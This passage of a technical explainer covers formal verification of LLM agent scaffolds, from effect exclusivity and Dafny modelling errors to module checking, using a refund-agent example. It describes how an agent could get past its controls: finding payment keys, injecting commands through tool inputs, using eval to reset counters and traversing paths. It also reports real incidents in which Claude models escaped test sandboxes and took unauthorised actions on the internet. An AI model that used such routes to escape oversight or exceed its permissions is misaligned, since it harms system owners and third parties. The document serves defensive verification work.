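The frame condition protects the scaffold's memory, but a model with direct access to the bank could still spend the shop's money without going through the scaffold. Moon and Varshney call the condition that rules this out *effect exclusivity*. Every externally visible effect available to the agent must pass through the scaffold's typed actions and appear in the proof as a *boundary event*, such as a payment or a file read.

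Suppose the shop runs the model with code execution on a machine that also stores the key to the payment service. The model can then find the key and pay out 500 without going through the scaffold. The scaffold's own payments still add up to at most 100, as the proof shows, but the shop has lost 500. The same loss can occur if the agent's reply promises a refund of 500 and a clerk pays it by hand, because that payment also bypasses the scaffold.

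An effect can also pass through the scaffold and still be missing from the proof. In the refund loop, the proof treats Lookup(order) as a harmless fetch of a record. If the scaffold pastes the order text into a database query, the model can return an order "number" that contains a command to change the database. Palumbo and colleagues state the corresponding obligations for their monitor, which must intercept actions before they take effect and base its decisions on facts that accurately describe the events.

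It might seem that one could avoid the condition by adding the model's direct actions to the proof. Ciliberto and colleagues work through what happens in that case. Applied to the refund agent, their analysis gives three outcomes when the model makes a direct payment of 500:

- The scaffold's records don't change. They still show at most 100, so they no longer describe the world.
- The records change to show 500, but the description of the tools doesn't include this change. The description is then wrong, and so are the proofs based on it.
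- The description does include the change. Then the cap can fail during any step, and nobody can prove P1. The Airlock would reject every request, so the agent could do nothing.

Their preferred solution is isolation, for which they prove a lemma. Divide everything in the system into a protected part and the rest. The protected part consists of the outside world, the records, and the internal state of whichever tool is running. The lemma needs two conditions:

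1. No step of the agent's own computation changes the protected part.
2. Whatever the other components can do to the protected part depends only on the protected part.

We can take any run of a tool during which the agent is also active and delete the agent's steps. The first condition ensures that deleting them doesn't change the protected part, and the second ensures that the remaining steps are still possible and have the same effects. By induction, whatever can happen to the protected part while the agent is active could also happen with the agent switched off.

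The shop can therefore study its payment tool once, without a model, and the results hold for every model it might use later. The model influences the tool only through the requests that the scaffold accepts.

Isolation is sufficient but not necessary. An agent may keep direct access to a service if the proof covers everything that any agent could do with that access. For example, the model can read the shop's public catalogue directly without violating P1.

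The lemma also does not establish whether the conditions hold on a given machine. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest a sandbox with no network route, except possibly to the model's provider, and no access to the Airlock's files, memory or credentials. A sandbox can also fail. Moon and Varshney mention a Linux kernel flaw that gave programs extra privileges and went unnoticed for almost ten years. Their theorem does not cover such flaws, and they recommend combining a verified scaffold with a sandbox.

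### A sandbox that was connected to the internet

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that an isolation assumption of this kind was false. The company tests how well its Claude models can attack computer systems, using invented targets in environments meant to be offline. The models reached the internet and broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the internet access to a misconfiguration inside a third party's test environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

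Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. This figure counts only the runs in which a model affected somebody's real system, so it does not measure how often an environment was connected. Even if that happened rarely, a proof that is supposed to cover every run would still fail.

These tests did not involve a verified scaffold, so no proof failed. They are still good evidence about effect exclusivity, because the people running them relied on the same premise and had strong reason to get it right, since their models were running without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic noted in a later assessment that Claude had also been told it was in a simulation without internet access. Such an instruction cannot support a proof, which depends only on the routes that actually exist. Trying to open an outside connection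 from within the environment before each run is a direct check.

The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from the same summer, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Isolation therefore did not fail, and a proof that assumes effect exclusivity would not have applied to that test.

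### Calls that never return

Havoc always produces a value, but a real call may hang. In the calculus of *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, a run gets stuck if the agent never produces a proposal, because no rule applies. P1 still holds, but P4 fails because the ticket stays open. The step limit doesn't help if the agent never reaches its next step.

The usual repair is a timeout that returns Invalid when the model takes too long. The timeout has to limit the total length of the call, because a server that sends one character a minute would never trigger a limit on silence. If the scaffold treats a late answer as the answer to the next question, P1 still holds, because the proof allows any answer to any question. But if the late answer starts a second round while another is in progress, the agent has the same problem as the two workers on one ticket.

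The Airlock of Ciliberto and colleagues repeatedly runs its own control routine while the agent prepares its next request. This routine can end the contract and refund the client when a deadline approaches. An agent that sends no request can't block the routine, but a tool that hangs can.

### When the answer is a program

Suppose the shop adds an action Calculate(expression), so that the model can work out partial refunds, and the scaffold passes the expression to Python's eval function. The range of the call now includes every Python expression. If spent is a global variable, the expression globals().update(spent=0) resets it, which violates the frame condition. Other expressions can open files or network connections, including one to the payment service, which violates effect exclusivity.

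A proof has to treat such an action as havoc on everything the interpreter can reach. This is how researchers who verify security protocols treat an attacker who may run any code. The guarantee then depends on the interpreter's limits:

| What runs the model's expression | What the proof must allow | Does P1 survive? |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator for arithmetic only | Any number as the result | Yes |
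| Python in a separate sandbox without network access or keys | Any text as the result, any change inside the sandbox | Yes, if the sandbox holds |
| Python inside the scaffold's own process | Any change to the scaffold, any payment | No |

In the middle row, the cap holds whatever the model runs, because no program in the sandbox can make a payment. The shop loses only guarantees about what the sandbox contains. If it also copied customer records into the sandbox, it could no longer guarantee that the model leaves them intact.

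A program may also contain an interpreter that its developers don't recognize as one. For example, LangChain's loading function built objects according to instructions in the data, so text from a model could control what it built.

### Mistakes in describing the call to the verifier

Even if the deployed system meets all these conditions, the engineer can describe the model call wrongly. In Dafny, the natural description is an external method without a body:

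```
method {:extern} AskModel(history: History, spent: int)
    returns (a: Action)
```

Moon and Varshney declare their model call in this way, and the verifier treats it as havoc a.

One mistake is to declare AskModel as a mathematical function instead of a method, which lets the verifier assume that equal prompts get equal answers. Suppose the scaffold calls the model to get an action and checks that the refund is within the cap, but then calls the model again with the same prompt to make the payment instead of using the stored answer. If AskModel is a function, both answers are equal and the verifier accepts the program. A real model could return Refund(60) for the check and Refund(6000) for the payment.

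Modeling the call as a function is safe if the function's arguments never repeat. Moon and Varshney describe a real model as a function of the whole history so far, which grows with every step and so never repeats. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* makes an agent's proposal depend on the oracle trace as well as on the state that the agent can see, so two calls in the same state can have different results. A function of the prompt alone is risky because programs repeat prompts, most often when they retry a failed call.

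Another mistake is to attach a postcondition that nobody has proved:

```
    ensures a.Refund? ==> 0 < a.amount && spent + a.amount <= 100
```

Dafny would check this line against the body of an ordinary method, but an external method has no body in Dafny, so the verifier assumes the line holds. P1 then becomes provable even if the programmer deletes the scaffold's test. The line has the same effect as an assume statement after the call, but it is easier to overlook because the declaration may be in another file. A postcondition on a model call is legitimate if code enforces it at run time. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this by rejecting answers that violate the postcondition and substituting the output of a verified fallback.

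Assumptions can also contradict each other. Suppose AskModel also returns a flag, refused, and an engineer writes two postconditions. One requires every refund amount to be positive. The other, meant to match an old parser, requires a refusal to come back as Refund(0). Each is plausible by itself, but together they imply that the model never refuses. The verifier therefore treats the code that handles refusals as unreachable and accepts anything there, even a goodwill payment of 500. To detect this, the engineer can put "assert false" at the start of every branch. If the verifier proves the assertion, no run can reach that branch under the stated assumptions, and the engineer should find out why.

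Ciliberto and colleagues include a similar test in their definition of an acceptable tool call. The tool's description must allow at least one outcome for the call, and every outcome it allows must satisfy the contract. Suppose the description of the payment tool covered only amounts up to 100. It would allow no outcome for a payment of 6000, so the claim that every allowed outcome respects the cap would be trivially true. Without the first requirement, that payment would therefore be acceptable.

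The property can also be trivially true. P1 refers to the ghost variable paid, which the engineer must update by hand in the proof. If the engineer forgets the update, paid stays at 0 and the verifier confirms that it never exceeds 100. Moon and Varshney found this kind of error when they had a language model write specifications. In one configuration, the model never wrote to a field that should have recorded the agent's effects, so the safety condition on that field was automatically true. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three quality checks they had designed to catch bad specifications. They propose also checking that the records in each safety condition can become non-empty. For the refund agent, one run in which paid rises above 0 would be enough.

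## What has been proved this way about real agent software?

PocketFlow is an open-source framework for building agents, with a core of about 100 lines of Python. Moon and Varshney used it for what they believe is the first deductive verification of an agent framework, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. Their proof is written in Dafny and represents the model call with the external method described earlier. The method has no postcondition, and its only precondition is that the scaffold's state is well formed. The scaffold must establish this before each call.

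### The soundness theorem

In the theorem, the scaffold and its specification are both *labelled transition systems*. Each has a set of states (one of them initial), a set of actions that the model can return, and a set of boundary events. In each step, the system starts in a state s, receives an action a, emits an event e and moves to a state s′. The same s and a may allow several outcomes but must allow at least one, so the system never gets stuck. When the scaffold rejects an action, it emits an event that stands for "no effect".

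The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on single steps, so it can constrain both what the scaffold emits and what it stores. For P1, it would require that no payment event brings the total above 100.

One transition system, M, is a short abstract specification, and the other, I, describes the implementation in detail. For the refund agent, I is the full loop, with its counter, flags and history, while M could store only the total paid so far. On Refund(a), M either refuses or, if a is positive and the new total is at most 100, pays a. Other actions have no effect on M.

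An engineer then defines a relation R between the states of M and I, and a relation Q between their events. Here R relates two states when M's total equals `spent`. Q pairs each payment with an equal payment and every other event with "no effect". I refines M if three conditions hold:

1. Initial: R relates the two initial states. In the example, both totals are 0.
2. Step simulation: if R relates the current states and I takes a step on an action, M can take a step on the same action so that R relates the new states and Q relates the two events. When the loop pays 60, M can pay 60. When the loop rejects a refund because nobody has looked up the order, M can refuse it too.
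3. Safety preservation: for every such pair of steps, if M's step satisfies M's policy, then I's step satisfies I's policy.

The third condition prevents Q from hiding events. Without it, an engineer could pair every real payment with M's "no effect" event, and the first two conditions would hold even for a scaffold that pays out any amount.

The theorem is that if M satisfies its policy on every step for every sequence of actions, and I refines M, then every step of I satisfies I's policy, whatever language model supplies the actions.

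To prove it, take any run of I and list the model's actions a0, a1, a2 and so on. By the first condition, R relates the initial states. If R relates the states after i steps, then by the second condition M can take a step on ai that keeps them related. By induction, M has a run with the same list of actions. M is safe for every list, so each step of this run satisfies M's policy, and by the third condition the run of I is also safe.

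The argument is a standard one in verification, and most of the work lies in establishing the two premises for an actual program.

The theorem is about events inside I, and a corollary extends it to the deployed agent's externally visible effects. If each of these effects corresponds to an event in I, then they all satisfy the policy. Dafny can't check this premise, which is called effect exclusivity.

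### The PocketFlow proof

An agent in PocketFlow is a directed graph. Each node does a piece of work and returns an action, which the framework uses to choose the edge to the next node. Moon and Varshney verified this dispatch loop for an interface with four kinds of action. The policy has three rules:

- The agent may read a file only if its path is under a configured workspace root.
- The agent may call a tool only if the tool is on an allowlist.
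- The agent may take another step only while its step counter is below a fixed bound.

The final lemma states the first two rules as conditions on lists that the scaffold keeps. For every recorded file path, `StartsWith(path, workspace_root)` must hold. If this test compares characters, as its name suggests, some paths outside the workspace can pass it. With the root `/work`, the path `/work/../etc/passwd` passes, although the operating system resolves it to `/etc/passwd`. The path `/workshop/salaries` also passes, although it is in a different directory. The proof would still be correct, but it would guarantee that the agent stays inside its workspace only if other code rejected or corrected such paths first.

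The allowlist also restricts only which tools the agent calls, not the arguments it passes to them. If the refund agent's payment function were on the list, this policy would let the agent pay any amount, so P1 would need a further rule and proof.

Moon and Varshney call such a mismatch between the formal policy and the intended one a property-completeness gap. They say a deployed system can also fail in two other ways, when an effect bypasses the modelled interface or when a refinement proof fails. Dafny detects only the failed proof.

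### The trusted base

The guarantee for a deployed agent depends on the following parts being right:

- the policy for I, and the relations that connect M to I;
- effect exclusivity;
- the parser and the small piece of Python behind the external method, which must deliver values of the action type;
- Dafny's verifier and its compiler.

The model, its training and its prompts are not on this list.

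Dafny's compiler translates the verified code into the Python that runs. The guarantee does not cover the original PocketFlow code. Moon and Varshney state that even for the compiled version, the theorem holds relative to the operational model I, not the running Python. They tested the compiled program on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events, which is useful evidence but not proof.

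The operational model also leaves out concurrency, so a proof about its one-step-at-a-time loop would not reveal failures that involve parallel actions. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found such failures by testing six agent frameworks with small programs that involve no language model. Five of the six can pause for human approval before an action. In all five, the pause stopped only one branch of the program, and an action in a parallel branch went ahead while the human was still deciding.

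### Using a language model to write the specification

Writing M, I and the relations by hand takes a long time, so Moon and Varshney built a seven-phase pipeline to do it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explores the source code and Claude Opus 4.7 writes the Dafny. For each path through the agent's graph, the pipeline generates a specification, checks its quality and runs the verifier. If the proof fails, the pipeline may repair only the proof file.

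Dafny rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it. However, the pipeline also generates the abstract policy and the relations between M and I. Dafny cannot check whether these express what the user wanted, so a person still has to read them.

A language model that sees the code may write a specification that merely describes what the code does. Given a refund loop that doesn't check for negative amounts, the model might specify that the scaffold pays whenever spent + amount is at most 100, which the faulty program satisfies. An *information barrier* is meant to prevent this. The step that writes the safety property receives a description of the interface and a template for the property, but not the implementation. Later steps see the code but can't weaken the property.

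Moon and Varshney express this as zero mutual information between the property and the implementation, given the interface, the template and the model's weights. Including the weights limits the claim, because PocketFlow has been public since 2024 and Claude may have learned its code during training. The interface description also comes from an earlier phase that explores the code.

Each specification must then pass three gates:

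1. Resolution: Dafny must be able to parse and type-check it within thirty seconds.
2. Vacuity: the pipeline strips the invariant down to a basic well-formedness condition and empties the proofs of the lemmas. Verification must now fail. If it succeeds, the specification demanded too little.
3. Discrimination: a language model introduces a plausible modelling error into the proof file. Verification must fail again.

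Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline four times on two workflows, comparing runs with and without the barrier. One workflow reads files, and the other retrieves documents to answer questions. Every path passed all three gates, and Dafny accepted every final proof. Verification took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. Runs without the barrier used 25–56% more than runs with it because the model also received the source code.

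The barrier made little difference for the file-reading workflow. The specification written without the barrier reflected the code in a few places, such as an extra condition on the history, but it did not merely restate the code.

### A safety rule about an empty list

The second workflow produced the trivially true safety condition mentioned earlier. The workflow's important effect is opening a document. The program records each opened document in a list called `docs_read` and checks it against `allowed_docs`, but the template had only the fields `tool_calls` and `allowed_tools`.

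With the barrier, the language model could use only the template's vocabulary, so it recorded each opened document as a tool call. The rule that every recorded tool call must be on the allowlist therefore restricted which documents the agent could open. Without the barrier, the model left `tool_calls` unchanged at every step, because the workflow had no tool calls in the template's sense. The list was always empty, so the allowlist rule was true whichever documents the agent opened.

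The vacuity gate did not detect this because it weakens the whole invariant at once. The weakened proof failed, as it should, but for reasons unrelated to tool calls. No gate checked whether each individual rule constrained anything.

The comparison favours the barrier, but it is based on only one workflow. The barrier's version also has a drawback: its rule refers to tools, so a reviewer has to know that "tool" means "document" here. The non-emptiness check that Moon and Varshney propose would have caught the error, but it would not catch a rule such as the prefix test, which constrains the agent, but too weakly.

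### How strong is the guarantee?

Moon and Varshney's ranking of guarantees puts red teaming, monitoring a model's reasoning, and ordinary sandboxes in the lowest class, *empirical*, along with tests. Alignment training can reach the *distributional* class if its assumptions hold. Only containment verification gives a *universal* guarantee in their table.

This claim is right for the theorem but too strong for a deployed agent. The corollary needs effect exclusivity, which in practice a sandbox usually has to enforce. By their own ranking, the sandbox offers only an empirical guarantee, so the claim that an agent cannot read outside its workspace is no stronger. An isolation mechanism with its own proof would narrow the gap between the theorem and the deployed agent.

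The example is also very small. Moon and Varshney say the real test will be interfaces with dozens of actions and more complicated dispatch logic. They report no task success rates, so their experiment doesn't show how useful an agent remains under such a policy. The method does scale to runs of any length, because it extends the proof of a single step by induction. Each new kind of action adds cases to that single-step proof.

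A shell remains the hardest case, because allowing an agent to use one allows almost any action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem (2026)* argues more generally that enforcement guarantees need a policy with precise semantics, typically over a well-defined vocabulary of actions.

### Larger policies and shell commands

Other projects have proved properties of an interpreter for agent programs (LLMbda), finite-state workflows (AgentVerify and Agentproof) and individual guarded model calls (SEVerA). *Lean4Agent (2026)* also verifies workflows, but relies on assumptions about what the model's steps achieve. Several recent systems instead place a verified checker between an arbitrary model and its tools.

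In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote such a checker in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. They proved that, for every history, it allows a call exactly when an independent definition of the policy does. Their policies for three customer-service domains contain 45 rules for 43 tools, so the approach has already been used for far more than four actions. The proof covers only the decision to allow a call, not the rest of the scaffold. It also assumes that the checker receives accurate facts and that every consequential call passes through it.

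Sankar and colleagues did measure how the checker affected usefulness. Across five Qwen models, agents without the checker executed at least 33 forbidden calls, and agents with it executed none. Average task success went from 72.7% to 70.9% when refusals came with an explanation, not a significant change. On a second benchmark, where the policy did not let agents write data, the checker reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The checker also refused general shell commands because it could not model their effects.

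*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to allow them. Tether runs each command on a disposable copy of the file system, records its system calls and holds back its network requests. It then translates the recorded behavior into abstract actions, such as copying or uploading a file, and checks these against a policy in Lean. The changes take effect only if the policy allows them. Franco and Gershenson's impossibility result does not apply because Tether checks what a program did in one run instead of predicting what it will do.

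On two benchmarks of coding agents, Tether blocked every attack within its scope, but it also wrongly blocked 2.3% of the harmless runs on one and 5.0% on the other. Its scope excludes some interactions that Tether cannot trace in detail, such as database queries. Its trusted base includes the tracing and the translation into abstract actions, so an error in either could let a forbidden effect through even if the proof about the policy is correct.

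Khan also built a gate, SoundGate, to repair the failures in the six frameworks. Its proofs concern a model of the gate's logic. To check that the Rust code behaves like the model, Khan ran the same 12 million random operations through both and found no disagreement. This is still testing, but it checks the link between model and program more rigorously than Moon and Varshney report doing. The proof effort also uncovered mistakes. Model checking revealed that a late rejection could mark an action as rejected after the gate had already released it.

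### The evidence in the wider field

Proofs about the scaffold are unusual. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and classified four as theorem proving, and these four verify generated code or policies. Their review does not include *Containment Verification*. They found no existing approach that is at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the intended meaning and able to preserve the agent's usefulness.

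Dantas and colleagues also graded the field's nine principal claims with GRADE, a scale from medicine for how certain a body of evidence is. Seven received the lowest grade, Very Low, two received Moderate and none received High. The grading was fairly lenient, since every claim started at High, whereas GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at Low. The review also has weaknesses, since one person did the original screening and a later check found that eleven relevant studies were missing.

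GRADE is a poor fit for a machine-checked theorem, because replication by another laboratory doesn't make the theorem more certain. But Moon and Varshney's claims about their pipeline are experimental. They made four runs on two small workflows with models from one company, and nobody else has replicated the results. Under the review's criteria, the evidence that the barrier improves specifications would also rate Very Low.

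The review identifies specification as the field's main bottleneck. In one benchmark it cites, GPT-4o translated planning problems into a formal language with valid syntax 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of the translations had the right meaning. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. Those models are old and the language was not Dafny, so the percentages are weak evidence about a current pipeline. However, the same kind of error occurred in the document-retrieval workflow with a much newer model, and the faulty specification had a valid proof.

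## How is a finite-state scaffold checked against every model behaviour?

Proofs in Dafny or Lean usually need someone to supply an invariant. If a scaffold has only finitely many states, a program can instead visit every state the scaffold can reach and look for a violation. Computer scientists call this *model checking*, where "model" means a mathematical description of the system, not a language model. The user gives the model checker this description and a property written in temporal logic, and the checker either confirms the property or returns a run that violates it.

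The description is a graph whose nodes are states and whose edges are possible steps. Each state is labelled with the basic facts that hold there. Standard model checking assumes a *closed* system, whose own state determines everything it can do next. An agent is an *open* system because some of its steps depend on what the language model returns.

### The refund agent as a graph

To check P2, the rule that no refund comes before a lookup, we only need to track whether a lookup has happened and whether the ticket is open. We can drop the amounts, the texts and the step limit. Replies, invalid answers and rejected refunds then all have the same effect, which we call "skip" in the table.

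| State | Who chooses the next step | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| ask0 (no lookup yet) | language model | look, skip0, closed |
| ask1 (lookup done) | language model | look, pay, skip1, closed |
| look | scaffold | ask1 |
| skip0 | scaffold | ask0 |
| skip1 | scaffold | ask1 |
| pay | scaffold | ask1 |
| closed | scaffold | closed |

The state being checked also omits the conversation history. The scaffold passes the history to the language model but never reads it, and a language model that may return anything can return the same answers without it.

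The graph over-approximates the real loop. It always allows a payment from ask1, although the real scaffold rejects every further refund once it has paid out 100. Any property that holds for all runs in the graph therefore also holds for all runs of the real loop.

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) describes single runs. G p means that p holds in every state of the run, and F p means that p holds in at least one. The formula p U q means that q holds at some point and p holds in every state before it. A system satisfies a formula if all its runs do. P2 becomes

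```
((not pay) U look)  or  G (not pay)
```

The part after "or" covers runs in which the model never requests a lookup. These runs violate the "until" formula, but they are harmless as long as the shop pays nothing.

A model checker turns the negation of the formula into a small automaton that recognises violations, and explores the graph and the automaton together. For P2, this amounts to searching from ask0 without passing through look. The search reaches only ask0, skip0 and closed, never pay, so P2 holds on all of the infinitely many runs.

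Suppose a programmer deletes the check on looked_up. The state ask0 gains an edge to pay, and the search finds the counterexample ask0 → pay. In the real program, this corresponds to a run where the model's first answer is Refund(60) and the scaffold pays it. The engineer can turn this run directly into a test.

Some counterexamples are false alarms. The graph has a run with eight payments on a ticket, but the real agent can make at most seven, because it has eight steps and needs one for a lookup. To prove the seven-payment limit, the engineer would have to put `steps` back into the graph.

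### A model that never closes the ticket

*Computation tree logic* (CTL) describes the tree of all runs that branch off from a state, so it can express that something remains possible, which LTL cannot. In its formulas, A means "on every path from here" and E means "on some path from here". The formula AG EF closed means that, from every state the agent can reach, some path leads to a closed ticket.

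An ordinary model checker confirms this formula for the refund agent, because both ask states have an edge to closed and every other open state leads back to one of them. But if the model returns Reply on every call, the agent never takes that edge and the ticket stays open forever.

In *Module Checking*, Kupferman and Vardi use two drink machines to illustrate the problem. The first chooses between tea and coffee itself, and the second lets the customer choose. Both have the same graph, so a standard tool reports that each machine can always eventually serve tea. This is wrong for the second machine if every customer wants coffee.

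Their remedy, *module checking*, starts from the tree of all possible runs. At each point where the environment moves, it may cut off any branches as long as it leaves at least one. Each resulting tree represents one possible environment, and the property must hold in all of them.

For an agent, each of these trees represents a language model. If the model always gives the same answer to the same history, its tree has one branch at each of the model's choices. If the model samples, the tree has a branch for every answer with non-zero probability. One of the trees has no Done branches, so it contains no closed ticket and AG EF closed fails.

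For LTL, module checking and ordinary model checking give the same answer. Cutting branches removes runs but never adds any, so a formula that holds on every run of the full tree also holds on every run of the smaller trees. Module checking includes the full tree, so a formula that fails there fails both checks. An engineer can therefore verify P2 with a standard model checker that does not treat the environment separately.

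Kupferman and Vardi also give a fast algorithm for formulas like AG EF closed. It collects the states from which a closed ticket stays reachable whatever the model refuses to do, and calls them safe:

- The state closed is safe.
- A state where the scaffold moves is safe if at least one next state is safe.
- A state where the model moves is safe if all next states are safe.

The algorithm applies these rules until it finds no more safe states. The property holds if every reachable state is safe. In the refund graph, only closed is safe. ask0 can be safe only if skip0 is safe, but skip0 leads only back to ask0.

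If the scaffold can close the ticket itself after a skip, skip0 and skip1 become safe. ask0 and ask1 remain unsafe because the model can return lookup requests forever. For every state to be safe, the scaffold must also be able to close the ticket after lookups and payments.

Over-approximation is unreliable for properties that contain E. The real loop stops after eight steps, so a ticket still open after eight replies stays open, even if the model would have returned Done next. Ordinary model checking of the graph misses this because the graph has no step limit. Godefroid's *Reasoning about Abstract Open Systems with Generalized Module Checking* addresses this problem by distinguishing steps the real system can certainly take from steps it may be able to take. The check can then return true, false or "unknown", and a true or false answer also holds for the real system.

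### The cost of checking every environment

*Module checking* (Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper, 2001), the journal version of the work, shows that open systems can be much harder to check. The table below includes CTL*, a logic that combines CTL and LTL.

| Properties | Ordinary model checking | Module checking |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| CTL | linear time | EXPTIME-complete |
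| CTL* | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| CTL with only "on every path" | linear time | linear time |
| EF p and AG EF p | linear time | linear time |

EXPTIME-complete problems need exponential time in the worst case. For 2EXPTIME-complete problems, the exponent itself grows exponentially.

Checking a formula against all environments is hard because an environment can cut branches. It can keep or cut one extra branch at each state, and so in effect label the tree in any pattern. The check is therefore as hard as determining whether some tree satisfies a given formula.

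For a fixed formula, though, checking time grows only polynomially with the number of states, and the formulas people write are usually short. Existing tools correctly check properties that must hold on every path, and they need only a small change to check EF p and AG EF p. Most properties a shop would want to prove about its refund agent are of these kinds.

Cutting branches still doesn't describe every environment. Suppose the model's provider secretly sends each ticket to one of two models. After a lookup, one always requests a refund and the other always returns Done. Consider the claim that either a payment is possible after every lookup, or something else is possible after every lookup. If the tree has one ask1 state after a lookup, that state keeps at least one branch, so at least one half of the claim must be true. The provider's hidden choice splits that state into two, one for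 each model, and both halves of the claim become false.

Kupferman and Vardi, in *Robust Satisfaction*, give a similar example with a cash machine and require a property to hold when the system runs alongside any other open system, including one with hidden choices. This stricter requirement matters only for formulas that mix demands on every path with demands on some path, and it does not affect P2. The problem remains EXPTIME-complete for CTL, but the time can now grow exponentially with the size of the system as well. They also prove that if some environment makes the system violate a property, then an environment with finitely many states does too, so the check covers environments of unlimited complexity.

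### Strategies for the scaffold

EF closed requires only that the scaffold and the model can reach a closed ticket together. The shop would rather know that the scaffold can get there without the model's help. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, introduced a logic (ATL) for such claims. The formula

```
<<scaffold>> F closed
```

means that the scaffold has a strategy that leads to a closed ticket whatever the model returns. With both players inside the brackets, the formula means the same as EF closed. With nobody inside, it means that every run reaches closed.

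An algorithm checks the formula by working backwards from the goal. It requires at least one good step where the scaffold moves, and every step to be good where the model moves. For this formula, the calculation is the same as for safe states. The original refund agent fails because its scaffold has no choices. It passes once the scaffold can close the ticket after any answer, and the winning strategy is to do so. Algorithms can also use such strategies to construct a scaffold.

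Checking an ATL formula takes time linear in the size of the graph and the formula. Checking ATL*, an extension that allows more complicated goals, is 2EXPTIME-complete. If the players see only part of the state, checking even ATL is undecidable in general.

*On Module Checking and Strategies* (Jamroga and Murano, 2014) proved that ATL can't express everything that module checking can, as researchers had long assumed it could. The natural translation of AG EF closed into ATL means that, for every strategy of the model, the ticket can always still be closed. But evaluating "can still be closed" in ATL discards the model's strategy, so a model that has not been returning Done may start to return it, which makes the formula true again.

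In module checking, any branches the environment removes stay removed. This suits a deployed language model, because its weights and settings determine in advance which answers it can give to each history. An engineer using an ATL tool should therefore put only the scaffold inside the coalition brackets, rather than ask what the scaffold and the model could achieve together.

### Which scaffolds can an algorithm decide?

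Replacing the model with an arbitrary choice of output removes its billions of weights from the verification problem. Whether an algorithm can decide the remaining problem depends on the scaffold's memory.

Even the full refund loop has a small state space. `spent` takes 101 values, `steps` takes 9, and `looked_up` and `open` take two each, so there are at most 101 × 9 × 2 × 2 = 3,636 combinations. The model can return infinitely many amounts, but the scaffold rejects any outside the range from 1 to 100, so the tool needs to try only one amount outside that range. The tool can then determine whether P1 holds by brute force, without the invariant that the deductive proof required.

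Checking is also decidable for some scaffolds with infinitely many states. If sub-agents can call further sub-agents, the scaffold needs a stack with no fixed limit. *Enriched MU-Calculi Module Checking* (2008) reports that module checking for such systems is 2EXPTIME-complete for CTL and 3EXPTIME-complete for CTL*. According to Jamroga and Murano, the problem becomes undecidable in general if the environment can't see the stack's contents.

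A scaffold that can store unlimited data and compute freely with it can simulate any computer. By Turing's result, no general algorithm can check such scaffolds, even if they never call a language model. The engineer has to look for an invariant instead.

A finite state space can also be too large to search, because the number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dantas and colleagues found that existing verified systems handle 5 to 30 actions, and that none of the studies they reviewed had used model checking on tasks with hundreds of actions. This limit matters most for tools that translate a particular plan into a graph, since longer plans produce larger graphs. The graph of a scaffold's loop doesn't grow with the length of the run, so the one in the table has seven states however many steps the agent takes.

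### Agentproof

Many agent frameworks already represent a workflow as a graph. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts these graphs automatically from LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. It checks them for structural defects such as dead ends and unreachable exits. It also translates temporal rules into automata and searches each automaton together with the graph. The search follows every edge, whichever branch the language model might choose, so it treats the model's choices as demonic.

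Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes. It found structural defects in 5 and found that 10 had no human approval step. They wrote the workflows themselves and included defects on purpose, so these numbers don't show how common such defects are in practice. The exhaustive graph search did find a violation that ten random runs per workflow missed, in a workflow that could send a draft email without human review.

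On artificial graphs with 5,000 nodes, the structural checks took about 0.1 seconds. That timing doesn't include the combined search for temporal rules, which for a fixed rule takes time at most proportional to the size of the graph.

The extracted graph contains the workflow's steps but not the values of its variables. If the refund agent's graph had one node for the model with edges to each tool, it would include a path straight to the refund. A search for violations of P2 would raise a false alarm, because the test of `looked_up` is in the program code but not in the graph. The developer could avoid this by making the lookup a compulsory step in the graph.

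The tool can also miss real problems. It recognises human approval steps in LangGraph by looking for "human" in their names, so a node called `humanize_text` could count as one. Some rules are weaker than they look. The rule `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve` is meant to require approval for deployments, but the automaton that Xavier and colleagues define for this pattern reports a violation only if a second deployment happens before an approval. A workflow that deploys once and never asks for approval therefore satisfies the rule.

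### AgentVerify

AgentVerify also combines a finite-state machine with temporal logic and treats the language model as a nondeterministic oracle. Dantas and colleagues classify it as model checking before execution, but its main experiment checked completed runs. An agent based on GPT-4-turbo worked through 15 synthetic scenarios, and the tool then checked the recorded traces against LTL formulas.

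The tool gave the correct verdict in 13 of 15 scenarios (86.67%), compared with 12 (80%) for a simpler method that checks each action separately. The difference was not statistically significant. Dantas and colleagues rate the study as having a high risk of bias.

Even perfect accuracy would not have proved a property for every model output, because a recorded trace contains only the answer the model gave at each call. Suppose the refund agent lacks its lookup test, but GPT-4-turbo happens to request a lookup first on every recorded ticket. All the traces satisfy P2, so a trace checker correctly reports no violation. A search of the scaffold's graph finds the missing test in one step, because it also follows the answers GPT-4-turbo didn't give.

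## Which properties survive when the model may return anything?

The refund agent satisfies P1 and P2 whatever the model returns, but it violates P4 for some outputs. A requirement can fail in two ways under this method. It may be false of the program being verified, in which every model call is a havoc, or it may be true of that program but false of the agent that the shop runs.

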